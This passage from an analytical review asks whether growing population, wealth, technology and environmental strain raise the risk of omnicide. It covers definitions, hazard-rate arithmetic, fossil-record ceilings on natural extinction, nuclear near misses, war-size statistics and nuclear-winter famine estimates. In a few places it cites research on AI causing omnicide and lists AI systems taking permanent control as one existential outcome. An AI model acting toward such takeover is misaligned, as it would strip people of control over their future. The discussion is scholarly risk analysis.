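# Whether growing human power raises the risk of omnicide, and what part AI plays

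## What omnicide means and what it is for its risk to grow

Omnicide is the killing of all or almost all humans, by human action or by systems that humans have built. For most of history nobody had the means to attempt it. Scientists and philosophers have treated it as a real possibility since the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs. They have since added engineered diseases, environmental collapse and artificial intelligence (AI) to the list of possible causes. A common view is that the danger grows as people become more numerous, richer and better equipped, and put more strain on the planet. Whether that is right depends largely on which outcome one means, what is growing, and what period one considers.

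### Omnicide, extinction and catastrophe

The definition above is close to Critch and Tsimerman's in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers events in which "all or almost all humans are killed", whether or not anybody meant to kill. They exclude extinction through falling births because they see killing as more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

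Human extinction is the end of the species from any cause. It overlaps with omnicide, but neither contains the other. An asteroid or a long decline in births could end the species without people killing anyone. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) projects that declining births will lead to extinction in the year 2394. It measures how the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 changed between 2020 and 2025, then applies the same rate of change until nobody is left. The date deserves little weight, because the projection extends a single five-year change over more than seventy further five-year periods and assumes that fertility in low-birth countries never climbs back above replacement level. The scenario is still a clear case of extinction without omnicide, since nobody is killed.

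Conversely, omnicide can happen without extinction. If an engineered disease killed 99% of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today, about 83 million would remain, close to the population of Germany, and the species might well recover. Critch and Tsimerman set no threshold for "almost all", so a disaster that killed 90% of people would be a borderline case.

A war that killed billions could fall well short of both. If a nuclear war and the famine after it killed five billion people, that would be by far the worst disaster in history, but more than three billion people would still be alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why a disaster that kills billions is still far from killing everyone. People live far apart and in very different conditions, some depend little on modern infrastructure, and the species can survive without its present states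 and industries. Anyone who argues that a disaster would end humanity therefore has to name a further mechanism that would reach the survivors too. The paper is about disasters that involve AI, but this point applies equally to wars and epidemics.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, covers outcomes that annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Sienicki and Sienicki describe two outcomes of the second kind in which people survive. In one, civilisation collapses and can never recover. In the other, humans lose all lasting influence over civilisation's direction, though they may live in material comfort. Permanence is hard to establish in either case,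 because a society that has not yet recovered may still do so later. Global catastrophe is the broadest term and means serious worldwide harm that most people might still survive.

| Event | Omnicide | Human extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war kills five billion people and the rest rebuild | No | No | No |
| An engineered disease kills 99% of people and the rest rebuild | Yes | No | No |
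| An engineered disease kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An asteroid kills everyone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Births fall until nobody is left | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take permanent control and people live on | No | No | Yes |

### The history of the word

The fear that humans might cause their own extinction spread some years before the word "omnicide" did. In *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, Torres (2023) dates the general preoccupation with it to an American bomb test in the Pacific in 1954, rather than to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race (quoted in Beard and Torres, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, 2024).

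The word joins the Latin for "all" to the ending of *homicide*. Dictionary.com's *omnicide* dates the word's first recorded use to between 1955 and 1960, and Merriam-Webster's *omnicide* gives 1959 without saying who used it. Some credit the British theatre critic Kenneth Tynan, but this is unconfirmed. A 1986 profile, the Los Angeles Times' *Octogenarian Coined ‘Omnicide’ During Lifelong Push for Peace*, credits the American philosopher John Somerville with inventing the word "a few years ago", but the dictionaries' dates rule this out. Somerville did campaign under the word, and in 1983 he founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide, as Beard and Torres record.

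Somerville's argument was partly about language. He told the Los Angeles Times that people had always used the word "war" for something that most of the human race survived and that one side could hope to win. A nuclear exchange would have neither feature, so he thought the word was misleading. He also calculated that the superpowers' 50,000 or so large nuclear weapons could kill the world's four to five billion people a dozen times over. That calculation shows how large the arsenals were, but it assumes that the explosions could reach everyone. Without some mechanism that would also kill the survivors in remote places, a nuclear war might kill billions and still not be omnicide.

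In those decades, the word often covered more than people. The Los Angeles Times defined it as the killing of all life. The political theorist Christian Bay, in a 1979 passage quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *humanicide*, used "omnicide" for the killing of everything and "humanicide" for the destruction of the human race. Merriam-Webster's definition now allows either all life or all human life. Critch and Tsimerman used the word for the killing of all or almost all humans, applied it to AI, and sorted their scenarios by who, if anyone, intends the killing.

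### The four parts of human influence

"Human influence" is shorthand for the combined scale of population, economy, technical capability and environmental effect. The world's population is about 8.3 billion. Its economy produces goods and services worth roughly 120 trillion dollars a year and uses some 600 exajoules of primary energy. Technical capability, meaning what people know how to make and do, has no agreed unit, and any single number measures only part of it. One rough indicator of destructive capability is the stock of nuclear warheads, about 12,000. Environmental effect also has many parts, which researchers on planetary boundaries try to track together. The most familiar measure is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, now above 425 parts per million, compared with about 280 before industrialisation.

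These four have mostly risen together since 1945, but they can change at different rates or in different directions, and some already have. Population now grows by less than 1% a year and output by about 3%. Many demographers expect population to peak and begin to fall within this century, but technology could keep advancing after that. Capability can also jump, as it did in the summer of 1945, when the first atomic bomb took only a few weeks to change what a government could do. The number of people and the state of the atmosphere hardly changed in those weeks. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, and its concentration kept rising when the pandemic cut output and energy use in 2020, because emissions fell but didn't stop.

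The number of nuclear warheads, by contrast, has fallen by more than four fifths since the 1980s, when it stood above 70,000, while the world's population has grown by more than half. But people still know how to build the weapons, so the arsenal has shrunk without a matching loss of the underlying capability.

If each part can move separately, each may also affect the danger differently. Write *P* for population, *Y* for the economy and its energy use, *K* for technical capability and *E* for environmental effect, and let δ be the risk of omnicide per year. The change in risk over time is then

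dδ/dt = (∂δ/∂P)(dP/dt) + (∂δ/∂Y)(dY/dt) + (∂δ/∂K)(dK/dt) + (∂δ/∂E)(dE/dt).

Each term multiplies how fast one part is growing by how much an increase in that part changes the risk when the others stay fixed. The terms can have different signs. A richer world might spend more on vaccines and food stores, which would make the economic term negative, while new weapons made the technical term positive. Nobody has measured these quantities. The formula is useful because it shows that "risk grows with human influence" is a claim about a sum, so evidence about one term doesn't settle whether the total is positive.

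### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The risk per year, δ, has a standard name in statistics. It is the hazard rate: the probability of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that the catastrophe has not happened yet. It can differ from one year to the next. To get through a century, humanity has to get through each year of it, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. If one cuts the years into shorter and shorter intervals, the product approaches

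S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds),

where S(t) is the probability of reaching time *t* without the catastrophe. The integral is the cumulative risk, which is simply the hazard rate added up over the period. The probability that the catastrophe happens by time *t* is 1 − S(t).

At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk over a century is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. S is then e⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.905, so the probability of catastrophe is about 9.5%. Adding the yearly risks would give 10%, which is slightly too high because it includes risk from years that humanity might not survive to reach. The same yearly rate gives about 63% over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand. Because the probability depends so heavily on the period, Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist that a probability of extinction means little until one states its time span.

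They also separate the chance that a dangerous process begins from the chance, which they write as *Q*, that humanity avoids extinction once it has begun. The same split works for omnicide. If disasters of some kind start at a rate λ per year, and humanity escapes omnicide in a share *Q* of them, that kind of disaster contributes

δ = λ(1 − Q)

to the hazard rate. With invented numbers, a type of war that has a 1% chance of starting in any year and a 2% chance, once started, of killing almost everyone adds 0.02% a year. If growth made such wars twice as likely to start but left people twice as likely to avoid the worst outcome, in the sense that 1 − Q fell by half, the hazard of omnicide would not change at all, although the world would suffer twice as many wars. So a rising danger of global catastrophe does not, without more evidence, establish a rising danger of omnicide.

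### Three claims that people run together

People who say that growing human power threatens the species may mean any of three things:

1. The yearly risk is higher now than it was before 1945.
2. The yearly risk rises as human influence grows.
3. Catastrophe is certain in the end.

*The Search for signals of technological activities in the galaxy* (2010), a paper in Spanish, shows how easily an argument can move from one item on this list to another. It argues that humanity has had the technology to cause its own extinction since the end of the Second World War, that the available weapons have grown exponentially more lethal, and that self-annihilation could come within the next few centuries. The estimate is based on a statistical pattern in violent deaths, ranging from single killings in terrorist attacks to the Second World War, which killed something like 70 million people. Killing everyone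 alive today would take an event more than a hundred times larger than that war, and a pattern in smaller events is weak evidence that violence can reach that scale.

The comparison with 1945 is the most modest of the three claims. Before then, the risk of extinction came almost entirely from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and the hazard of omnicide was close to zero because humans lacked the means. Any appreciable anthropogenic risk, or risk from human activity, therefore makes the claim true. The year is only a marker, since the United States had at most a handful of bombs in 1945 and the large arsenals came later.

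None of that implies that the risk keeps rising. Suppose the hazard rate climbed to 0.1% a year as the arsenals grew and has stayed there ever since. The present would then be more dangerous than 1940, but the yearly risk would have been constant for decades while population and output grew. A pure state risk, which persists for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, behaves this way. Transition risk, which comes from developing a new technology, would instead raise the hazard rate around each invention, and the rate could fall back afterwards. Showing that risk rises with human influence requires evidence of how the hazard rate has responded to growth, which a comparison of two dates cannot provide.

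Even if the risk rises and falls in exact proportion to human influence, catastrophe is not bound to happen. By the formula for S(t), it becomes certain only if the cumulative risk grows without limit. For example, suppose human influence doubles over the coming century, steadily raising the hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, and then halves in every century after that. The first hundred years add 0.15 to the cumulative risk, and all the later centuries together add about 0.29. The total is about 0.44, which gives a probability of a little over 35% that the catastrophe ever happens. That is terribly high, but far from certain. Influence might also keep growing without raising the risk. This is the hope behind the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk of extinction is high now but will fall lastingly if humanity survives the present period. Even a lasting fall might not be enough,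 because S(t) still goes to zero if the hazard rate levels off anywhere above zero and stays there for ever.

For the same reason, catastrophe can be eventually certain even if the other two claims are false. If the hazard rate were a constant one in a million per year, both before and after 1945, catastrophe would be certain over unlimited time, though for omnicide this also assumes that no natural disaster ends the species first. The average wait would be a million years, and the probability over the next century would be about 0.01%.

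## The natural risk of extinction and the record since 1945

Judging whether the yearly risk of extinction is higher now than before 1945 requires an estimate of the earlier risk. There are no past human extinctions to count, and adding up estimates for each known natural hazard would omit any undiscovered ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid this problem by starting from how long humans have already survived. The combined extinction rate from all natural hazards, known or unknown, cannot have been so high that surviving this long would have been extremely unlikely.

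### A ceiling from the fossil record

They assume a constant hazard rate μ, which fits the fossil histories of many groups of species fairly well. The probability of surviving *t* years is then e^(−μt). For each value of μ, they calculate the probability of the actual record of survival and divide it by the probability under a very low rate of one in 100 million a year. This ratio is the relative likelihood. They have modest confidence that the true rate is no higher than the value of μ at which the ratio falls to 0.1, and are nearly certain that it is no higher than the value at which the ratio falls to one in a million.

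Because survival is almost assured under the very low rate, one can simply set e^(−μt) equal to the chosen likelihood *L* and solve, which gives μ = −ln(*L*)/*t*. With *L* = 0.1 and *t* = 2 million years, μ is 2.3 divided by 2 million. That is about 1 in 870,000 a year, or 1 in 8,700 a century. The result depends on when one starts the clock:

| Starting point | Years of survival | Ceiling on yearly risk, modest confidence | Ceiling on yearly risk, near certainty |
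|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The ceiling that people usually quote, 1 in 870,000 a year, is the most generous reading of the data. It counts the survival of the whole genus *Homo*, although several of its species died out. The highest fossil-based estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. This is above that ceiling but well below the ceilings based on *Homo sapiens* alone. Other estimates for mammals are much lower. A cautious reader might prefer 1 in 87,000, which relies only on our own species' 200,000-year record.

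Known hazards occur at rates well below either figure. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Very large volcanic eruptions appear to be an exception, since one estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years, but humans have survived them. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago was the most severe in two million years, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that did well before and after it.

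The record shows only that the human line never died out. A natural disaster could still have killed nearly everyone, and some researchers have argued that the Toba eruption did reduce humanity to a small remnant, though the evidence is disputed.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far, whatever the odds of extinction were. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy their observers occur. In one of their examples, each period has an even chance of a huge eruption, and humans have a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. Most histories that still contain people will be unusually quiet, so survivors should expect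 to find an eruption in only about one period in eleven. The true rate is 5.5 times what they see.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this survivorship bias could distort their ceiling. They added a second random event, the moment when humans become able to study their own past, and recalculated the likelihoods on the condition that this event came before extinction. In their simplest model, the event occurs at random at a constant rate, and the ceilings rise by less than a factor of two however low that rate is. The ceilings rise so little because, in a very dangerous world, the few lineages that produce scientists do so early, and those scientists look back on a short past. A long past is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate.

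The defence fails if observers always take the same time to develop. If humans needed 195,000 years to develop science, every human scientist would look back on at least 195,000 years of survival, and the record would be almost uninformative. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed time is implausible because it leaves no room for chance in cultural development. Some African communities were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

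Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks that no correction is necessary in the first place. The adjusted calculation takes it for granted that humans lasted long enough to become observers, then asks what the rest of the record adds. But lasting that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, and ought to count. With all the evidence included, the likelihood is

*F*(*t*) × e^(−μt),

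where *F*(*t*) is the probability that humans have become observers by now, given that they are still alive. Since *F*(*t*) doesn't depend on μ, it drops out of every comparison between rates, and the original ceiling returns unchanged. In the eruption example, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence never depended on the eruptions. She and a human would have the same geological evidence, and he can see no reason why they should draw different conclusions from it. His argument relies on a contested view of how people should reason about their own place in the world. For the natural ceiling, though, little hangs on the dispute unless one accepts something close to the fixed-time model.

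### Old hazards and a new civilisation

Another objection is that humanity's 200,000 years of survival provide no evidence about how natural hazards would interact with modern society. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, accepts that asteroids and volcanoes are probably about as frequent as they ever were, but the people they would strike now live very differently. A solar storm like that of 1859, which recurs every 100 to 500 years on most estimates, would have done hunter-gatherers no harm, but today it could disable power grids and satellites. A lethal germ that once died out in an isolated band, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread by plane. Between 1990 and 2018, seven asteroid or meteor events prompted some kind of military reaction, and Baum fears that a government could mistake such an explosion for a nuclear attack.

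The objection is right, but it mainly limits where the ceiling applies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their figure only to risks that have stayed constant or declined. They also show how to use it when modern life has made a natural hazard worse. Anyone who thinks natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the species each year must also think that modern conditions have multiplied the danger at least 14 times, or at least 870 times on the tightest ceiling. Most of the risk would then come from modern conditions.

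Much of Baum's case is also about the collapse of civilisation, which he thinks is likelier than extinction for nearly every hazard he considers. He doesn't put a number on the risks, and he grants that the long record makes any frequent and unsurvivable natural hazard very improbable. He argues hardest for a risk of extinction from pandemics, because he thinks the record is compatible with even a high present risk. He may be right, but a germ would still have to reach and kill people in remote places, and air travel only partly explains how it could.

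For a comparison with 1945, then, the ceiling applies to the natural background risk, and the new weaknesses count as human additions to it. This division is imperfect because some of the weaknesses are older than 1945. Ships and trains, for example, spread the influenza pandemic of 1918 around the world. The risk in 1930 may therefore have been somewhat above the Stone Age level. Other changes, such as modern medicine and a larger, more widely spread population, have probably lowered the risk.

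### Eighty-one years without extinction

The record of survival with nuclear weapons is far shorter. From 1945 to 2026 is 81 years. If the yearly probability of extinction had been *p* throughout, the probability of getting through them all would have been (1 − *p*)⁸¹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036.

At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore excludes only yearly risks above about 3.6%. A yearly risk just below that would make extinction within a century about 97% likely, so the calculation rules out almost no estimate that anyone seriously holds. Humanity would have had a 44% chance of surviving from 1945 to 2026 if the risk were 1% a year, a 92% chance if it were 0.1%, and a chance of more than 99.9% if it were at the natural ceiling. Survival since 1945 is mild evidence for a yearly risk of 0.1% over 1%, but almost no evidence for zero human-made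 risk over 0.1%.

Choosing a later start date weakens the result further. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, when both superpowers had large arsenals. The 71 years since then rule out only annual risks above about 4.1%. For a technology that has existed for ten years, the equivalent figure is 26%.

Survivorship bias may weaken the inference too. Ćirković and colleagues wrote that for events certain to extinguish humanity "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". If they are right, survival since 1945 doesn't support even the 3.6% limit. The reply about lucky lineages producing scientists early doesn't directly apply here, because scientists already existed in 1945. Thomas's argument still applies, and would leave the limit unchanged. So survival since 1945 gives at most a very loose limit on the risk,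 and possibly none.

The record since 1945 is too short to rule out a high risk, but only other evidence could show that the risk is actually high. Baum presents, and then criticises, a simple argument that infers a higher risk from the shorter record. It uses a formula that puts the annual probability of something that has never happened at 1/(3*n*), where *n* is the number of years without it. For 200,000 years of natural hazards, this gives about 2 in a million a year. For the 77 years from 1945 to 2022, it gives about 0.4% a year, more than a thousand times as high. The whole difference comes from *n*, so the formula would give the same 0.4% for a harmless invention of 1945.

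### What near misses add

Some of that evidence comes from occasions when nuclear war nearly started. Hellman compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss that has so far always landed tails, and argues that how the coin landed is also evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the coin teetered on its edge, and President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Engineers use partial failures in the same way. Before a Concorde crashed in 2000, the aircraft had a perfect safety record, but its tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Someone who had studied those failures might have seen the danger before the crash.

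Hellman applies this method to deterrence and estimates the risk of major nuclear war to be on the order of 1% a year. He offers this as a rough figure, and its inputs are uncertain. During the Cuban crisis, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo before a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would have been used, but Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, note other accounts in which the submarine was never close to firing. They collected 60 historical incidents but declined to estimate a probability from them, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. Lewis and Pelopidas (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, are among those who think many came quite close, while the French analyst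 Bruno Tertrais holds that none since the Second World War did.

Such guesses can also imply an implausibly high total risk when combined. *nuclear war anthropics*, an online forum thread, quotes the podcast host Julia Galef, who said in 2021 that she would have given many of the near misses about a 25% chance of ending in war, until she noticed what that implied. If ten independent incidents each had a 25% chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be under 6%. The individual guesses were probably too high. Survivorship bias could in principle explain such luck, but it is a less likely explanation because, as one commenter replied, a nuclear war would leave many survivors who could look back on it.

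Near misses are therefore real evidence that a nuclear war could start, but weak evidence of how often one would. They provide almost no evidence about whether such a war would kill everyone.

### How the two risks compare

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end the species through nuclear winter, the cooling that follows when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. On Kennedy's odds, the risk in 1962 would then have been more than four times their most conservative ceiling on natural extinction risk. For an ordinary year, Hellman's 1% multiplied by one in a thousand gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is almost nine times the tightest ceiling but slightly below the cautious one of 1 in 87,000.

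The assumption matters less if one asks how small the human-made risk would have to be for the present to be no more dangerous than the past. For omnicide alone, it would have to be close to zero. For total extinction risk, it could be larger, because modern technology might have reduced the natural risk. But even eliminating natural risk completely would have reduced the total by at most about 1 in 870,000 a year, on the tightest ceiling. At Hellman's rate of war, nuclear weapons alone would cancel that reduction if one major nuclear war in 8,700 ended the species, or one in 870 on the cautious ceiling. Engineered diseases and AI would add to the human-made risk.

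The yearly risk of extinction is therefore probably higher now than before 1945, because the natural risk is very low and it is hard to be nearly certain that no human technology could kill everyone. The loose upper limit on the modern risk is not evidence for this conclusion. Another few decades of survival would do little to make us nearly certain, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to argue from what weapons and other technologies can physically do.

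## More destructive weapons

The simplest reason to expect growing human power to end in omnicide is that weapons become more destructive. An army with spears could kill thousands of people, and a state with hydrogen bombs could kill hundreds of millions. Let *M* be the largest number of people that anyone could kill with the technology available at the time, and *N* the world's population. The argument is that *M* grows faster than *N* and must eventually overtake it. But *M* could level off below *N* if the last people are much harder to kill than the first. Even if *M* did reach *N*, the hazard rate would still depend on how likely anyone was to use the technology to kill everyone.

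### Lemarchand's extrapolation

Lemarchand (2010), who expects self-annihilation within the next few centuries, estimates how quickly weapons have become more lethal. His paper, *Búsqueda de señales de actividad tecnológica en la galaxia*, is about the search for signals from other civilisations, so he needs to estimate how long a technological civilisation lasts. He begins with a "lethality coefficient", the largest number of people that a weapon could kill in an hour, given its rate of fire, range, accuracy and reliability. By his figures, it rose 60-million-fold in a hundred years. He also expresses this as 600,000 a year, which is just the total divided by a hundred. If the growth was exponential, it was about 20% a year, doubling roughly every four years.

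Lemarchand also finds that the death tolls of violent events follow a power law, in which the probability of an event that kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α), so small events are common and large ones rare. He takes this as a sign of self-organised criticality. The standard illustration is a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time until it is always close to sliding. The next grain may move a few others or set off an avalanche, and nothing about the grain itself determines which. If human violence works like this, even the largest war can start without a special cause. Lemarchand combines data on 500 years of wars with data on modern terrorist attacks and extrapolates the pattern to an event that kills the whole population.

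Joining terrorist attacks and wars in a single distribution is a mistake, because they have different slopes. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives an exponent of about 2.4 to 2.5 for terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2005, and close to 1.5 for wars. Lewis Fry Richardson, the English meteorologist who began this field, had already found a similar break between events that killed fewer than about a thousand people and those that killed more. Lemarchand reports that battles have nearly the same slope as terrorist attacks, but he measures the share of a battle's participants who died, not the number of dead.

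### How large wars get

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset tested Richardson's ideas with modern methods on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) explains the results at more length. A new war of any size began every 1.91 years on average. A power law with an exponent of 1.53 fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, which means that wars at least ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare.

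Clauset found no detectable change in this pattern over the whole period. Five large wars (more than 26,625 battle deaths) began between 1940 and 2003, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939. But if the underlying process had never changed, a period at least that quiet would occur 62% of the time. The quiet would have to last about another century to be good evidence of a change. Assuming the process is unchanged, the chance of a war as large as the Second World War in any hundred years is 43%.

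The sizes of wars stayed within the same broad pattern throughout Clauset's period, which starts with muskets, ends with hydrogen bombs and includes most of Lemarchand's 60-million-fold rise. This casts doubt on the idea that deaths follow the lethality of weapons. Clauset calls the stability a mystery, though governments may simply have held back their worst weapons. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018) is closer to Lemarchand, since it finds that wars have become rarer but more destructive and also favours self-organised criticality. However, it adjusts its figures for world population growth. Clauset warns that such adjustments nearly always make violence appear to decline, even when nothing has changed in absolute terms, so the finding that wars are rarer may be partly a product of the method.

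In a newer study, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared each year's battle deaths with the previous year's within individual conflicts from 1946 to 2008. A conflict was about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as ten times less deadly. They conclude that wars become very large by escalating, and that neither length nor a violent start can account for the largest. Very large civil wars tended to die down, but the researchers found no such tendency in wars between states. That is worrying, although the evidence on wars between states covers only 97 year-to-year changes in 18 conflicts, none of which was a nuclear war.

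### Why the curve cannot be extended to everyone

Clauset's figures make it easy to calculate what the extrapolation would imply. Wars above his threshold begin at a rate of 51/(95 × 1.91), or about 0.28 a year, so wars with at least *x* battle deaths should begin at a rate of

0.28 × (*x*/7,061)^(−0.53) per year.

For a billion deaths, the formula gives about one war every 1,900 years, with a median wait of about 1,300 years. Clauset's own median is 1,339 years, according to Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*. For 8.3 billion deaths, the formula gives one war every 5,900 years, or a probability of about 1.7% per century.

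This estimate is unreliable because it is so sensitive to the exponent. Moving the exponent by its standard error of 0.07 in either direction changes the estimate to 0.6% or 4.4%. With the terrorism exponent of 2.4, it would be about one in 11 million. The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the largest war on record, which had 16.6 million battle deaths. Other curves, such as the log-normal, fit the recorded wars about as well but imply different risks of larger wars.

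A more basic problem is that the formula counts battle deaths, which are mainly deaths of soldiers, and nobody could raise an army of 8.3 billion. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) avoids this problem by including civilians. It covers 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and finds a tail so heavy that the average number of deaths appears to be infinite. If the average really were infinite, Cirillo and Taleb write, annihilation would be "just a matter of time". But no war can kill more people than there are, so the true average must be finite, and a power law of this kind has to bend or stop before the death toll exceeds the world's population.

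Cirillo and Taleb set the upper limit at the world's population, stretch the scale so that the limit moves to infinity, fit the curve on that scale, and convert the result back. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, scaled to the population of 2015, the corrected average is 36.9 million deaths, about twice the average of the recorded conflicts. They rightly conclude that the historical average understates the danger of very large wars. But they assume the upper limit rather than estimating it. The worst conflict in their data, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of the world's population at the time, over several decades. We can't determine from the historical record whether the limit today is 19%, 90% or everyone.

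Some political scientists think the upper limit on war deaths is well below the whole population. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are rarer than a power law would predict, because governments can manage only so many fronts and alliances, and because public pressure for peace mounts as more of the population is drawn in. A week-long nuclear war might end before either constraint took effect. It would also kill by means that hardly appear in the record of past wars, so extrapolating from that record could produce an estimate that is too low as easily as one that is too high. Clauset told Nautilus that nobody should use his billion-death figure as a prediction and that its plausibility is "unknowable". Steven Pinker, the best-known advocate of the view that violence has declined, accepts in a passage quoted in *Hemoclysm Working Paper* that a war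 on that scale is "not astronomically unlikely". To find out whether a war could kill everyone, one has to examine how the weapons kill.

### From burning cities to famine

Blast, heat and radiation kill people near the targets of a nuclear attack, but smoke could also harm people on other continents. Bombs dropped on cities would start enormous fires, and the hot air would carry soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain. Sunlight heats it and lifts it higher, and winds spread it around the world. With less sunlight reaching the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and crops ripen late or fail. The effects would be worst in the first few years and last about a decade.

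In 2022 Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would run out of food after a nuclear war. They modelled six amounts of soot, five from wars between India and Pakistan and one from a war between the United States and Russia that also strikes China, Japan and western Europe. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites their main estimates of more than two billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than five billion from one between the United States and Russia.

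| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
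| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest of these wars, calories from the main crops fall by an average of 7% over the first five years, which would be a worse shock than any since international records began in 1961. In the largest, they fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fishing could not make up the difference, since wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

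The number of deaths would depend heavily on what people decided to do after the war, as well as on the weather. The figures in the last column are for a world in which international trade in food stops, people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and each country gives as many of its people as possible just enough to survive. If countries instead shared food equally across the world, wasted none and ate all the crops they now feed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Such cooperation seems unlikely after a nuclear war.

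### The dispute over soot

What happens after the fires depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and modellers disagree about the amount. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires in detail and concluded that they would produce less soot and send less of it high enough to spread and persist. Their results imply that a regional war would have only a modest effect on the climate. Alan Robock and Owen Toon, two of Xia's co-authors, have objected that the simulated district contained too little fuel to produce a firestorm.

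Smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere, climbed further as the sun warmed it, and stayed there for months. This confirms that the lifting mechanism works. But those fires put at most about 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 250 times less than in the smallest war scenario, and forests burn differently from cities of concrete and steel.

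The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent assessment requested by the US Congress, did not side with any of the rival modeling groups. It found the greatest uncertainty in the first and last steps of the analysis, which cover the fires and their emissions and the responses of people and ecosystems, and it found that errors build up from one step to the next. It recommended that rival groups run their models on the same cases to show why their results differ. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the full range of possible outcomes. Scientists remained divided after the assessment, as the title of Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) suggests.

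The 150-million-tonne case is therefore best read as a severe possibility. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* starts from that case but treats it as one outcome in a range. It lists the number of cities hit, the smoke they produce and the share of smoke that rises high enough among the unknowns. If Reisner and colleagues are right, famine deaths could be far lower. The severe case is still the right one for examining whether nuclear war could kill everyone, because a milder war would be even less likely to do so.

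### Why the last survivors are hard to kill

Xia and colleagues used a world population of 6.7 billion. In their worst case, 360 million people die in the attacks and 5.3 billion more run out of food, a total of about 85%. At least a billion people would survive. That outcome is close to the imprecise lower threshold for omnicide, but far from extinction.

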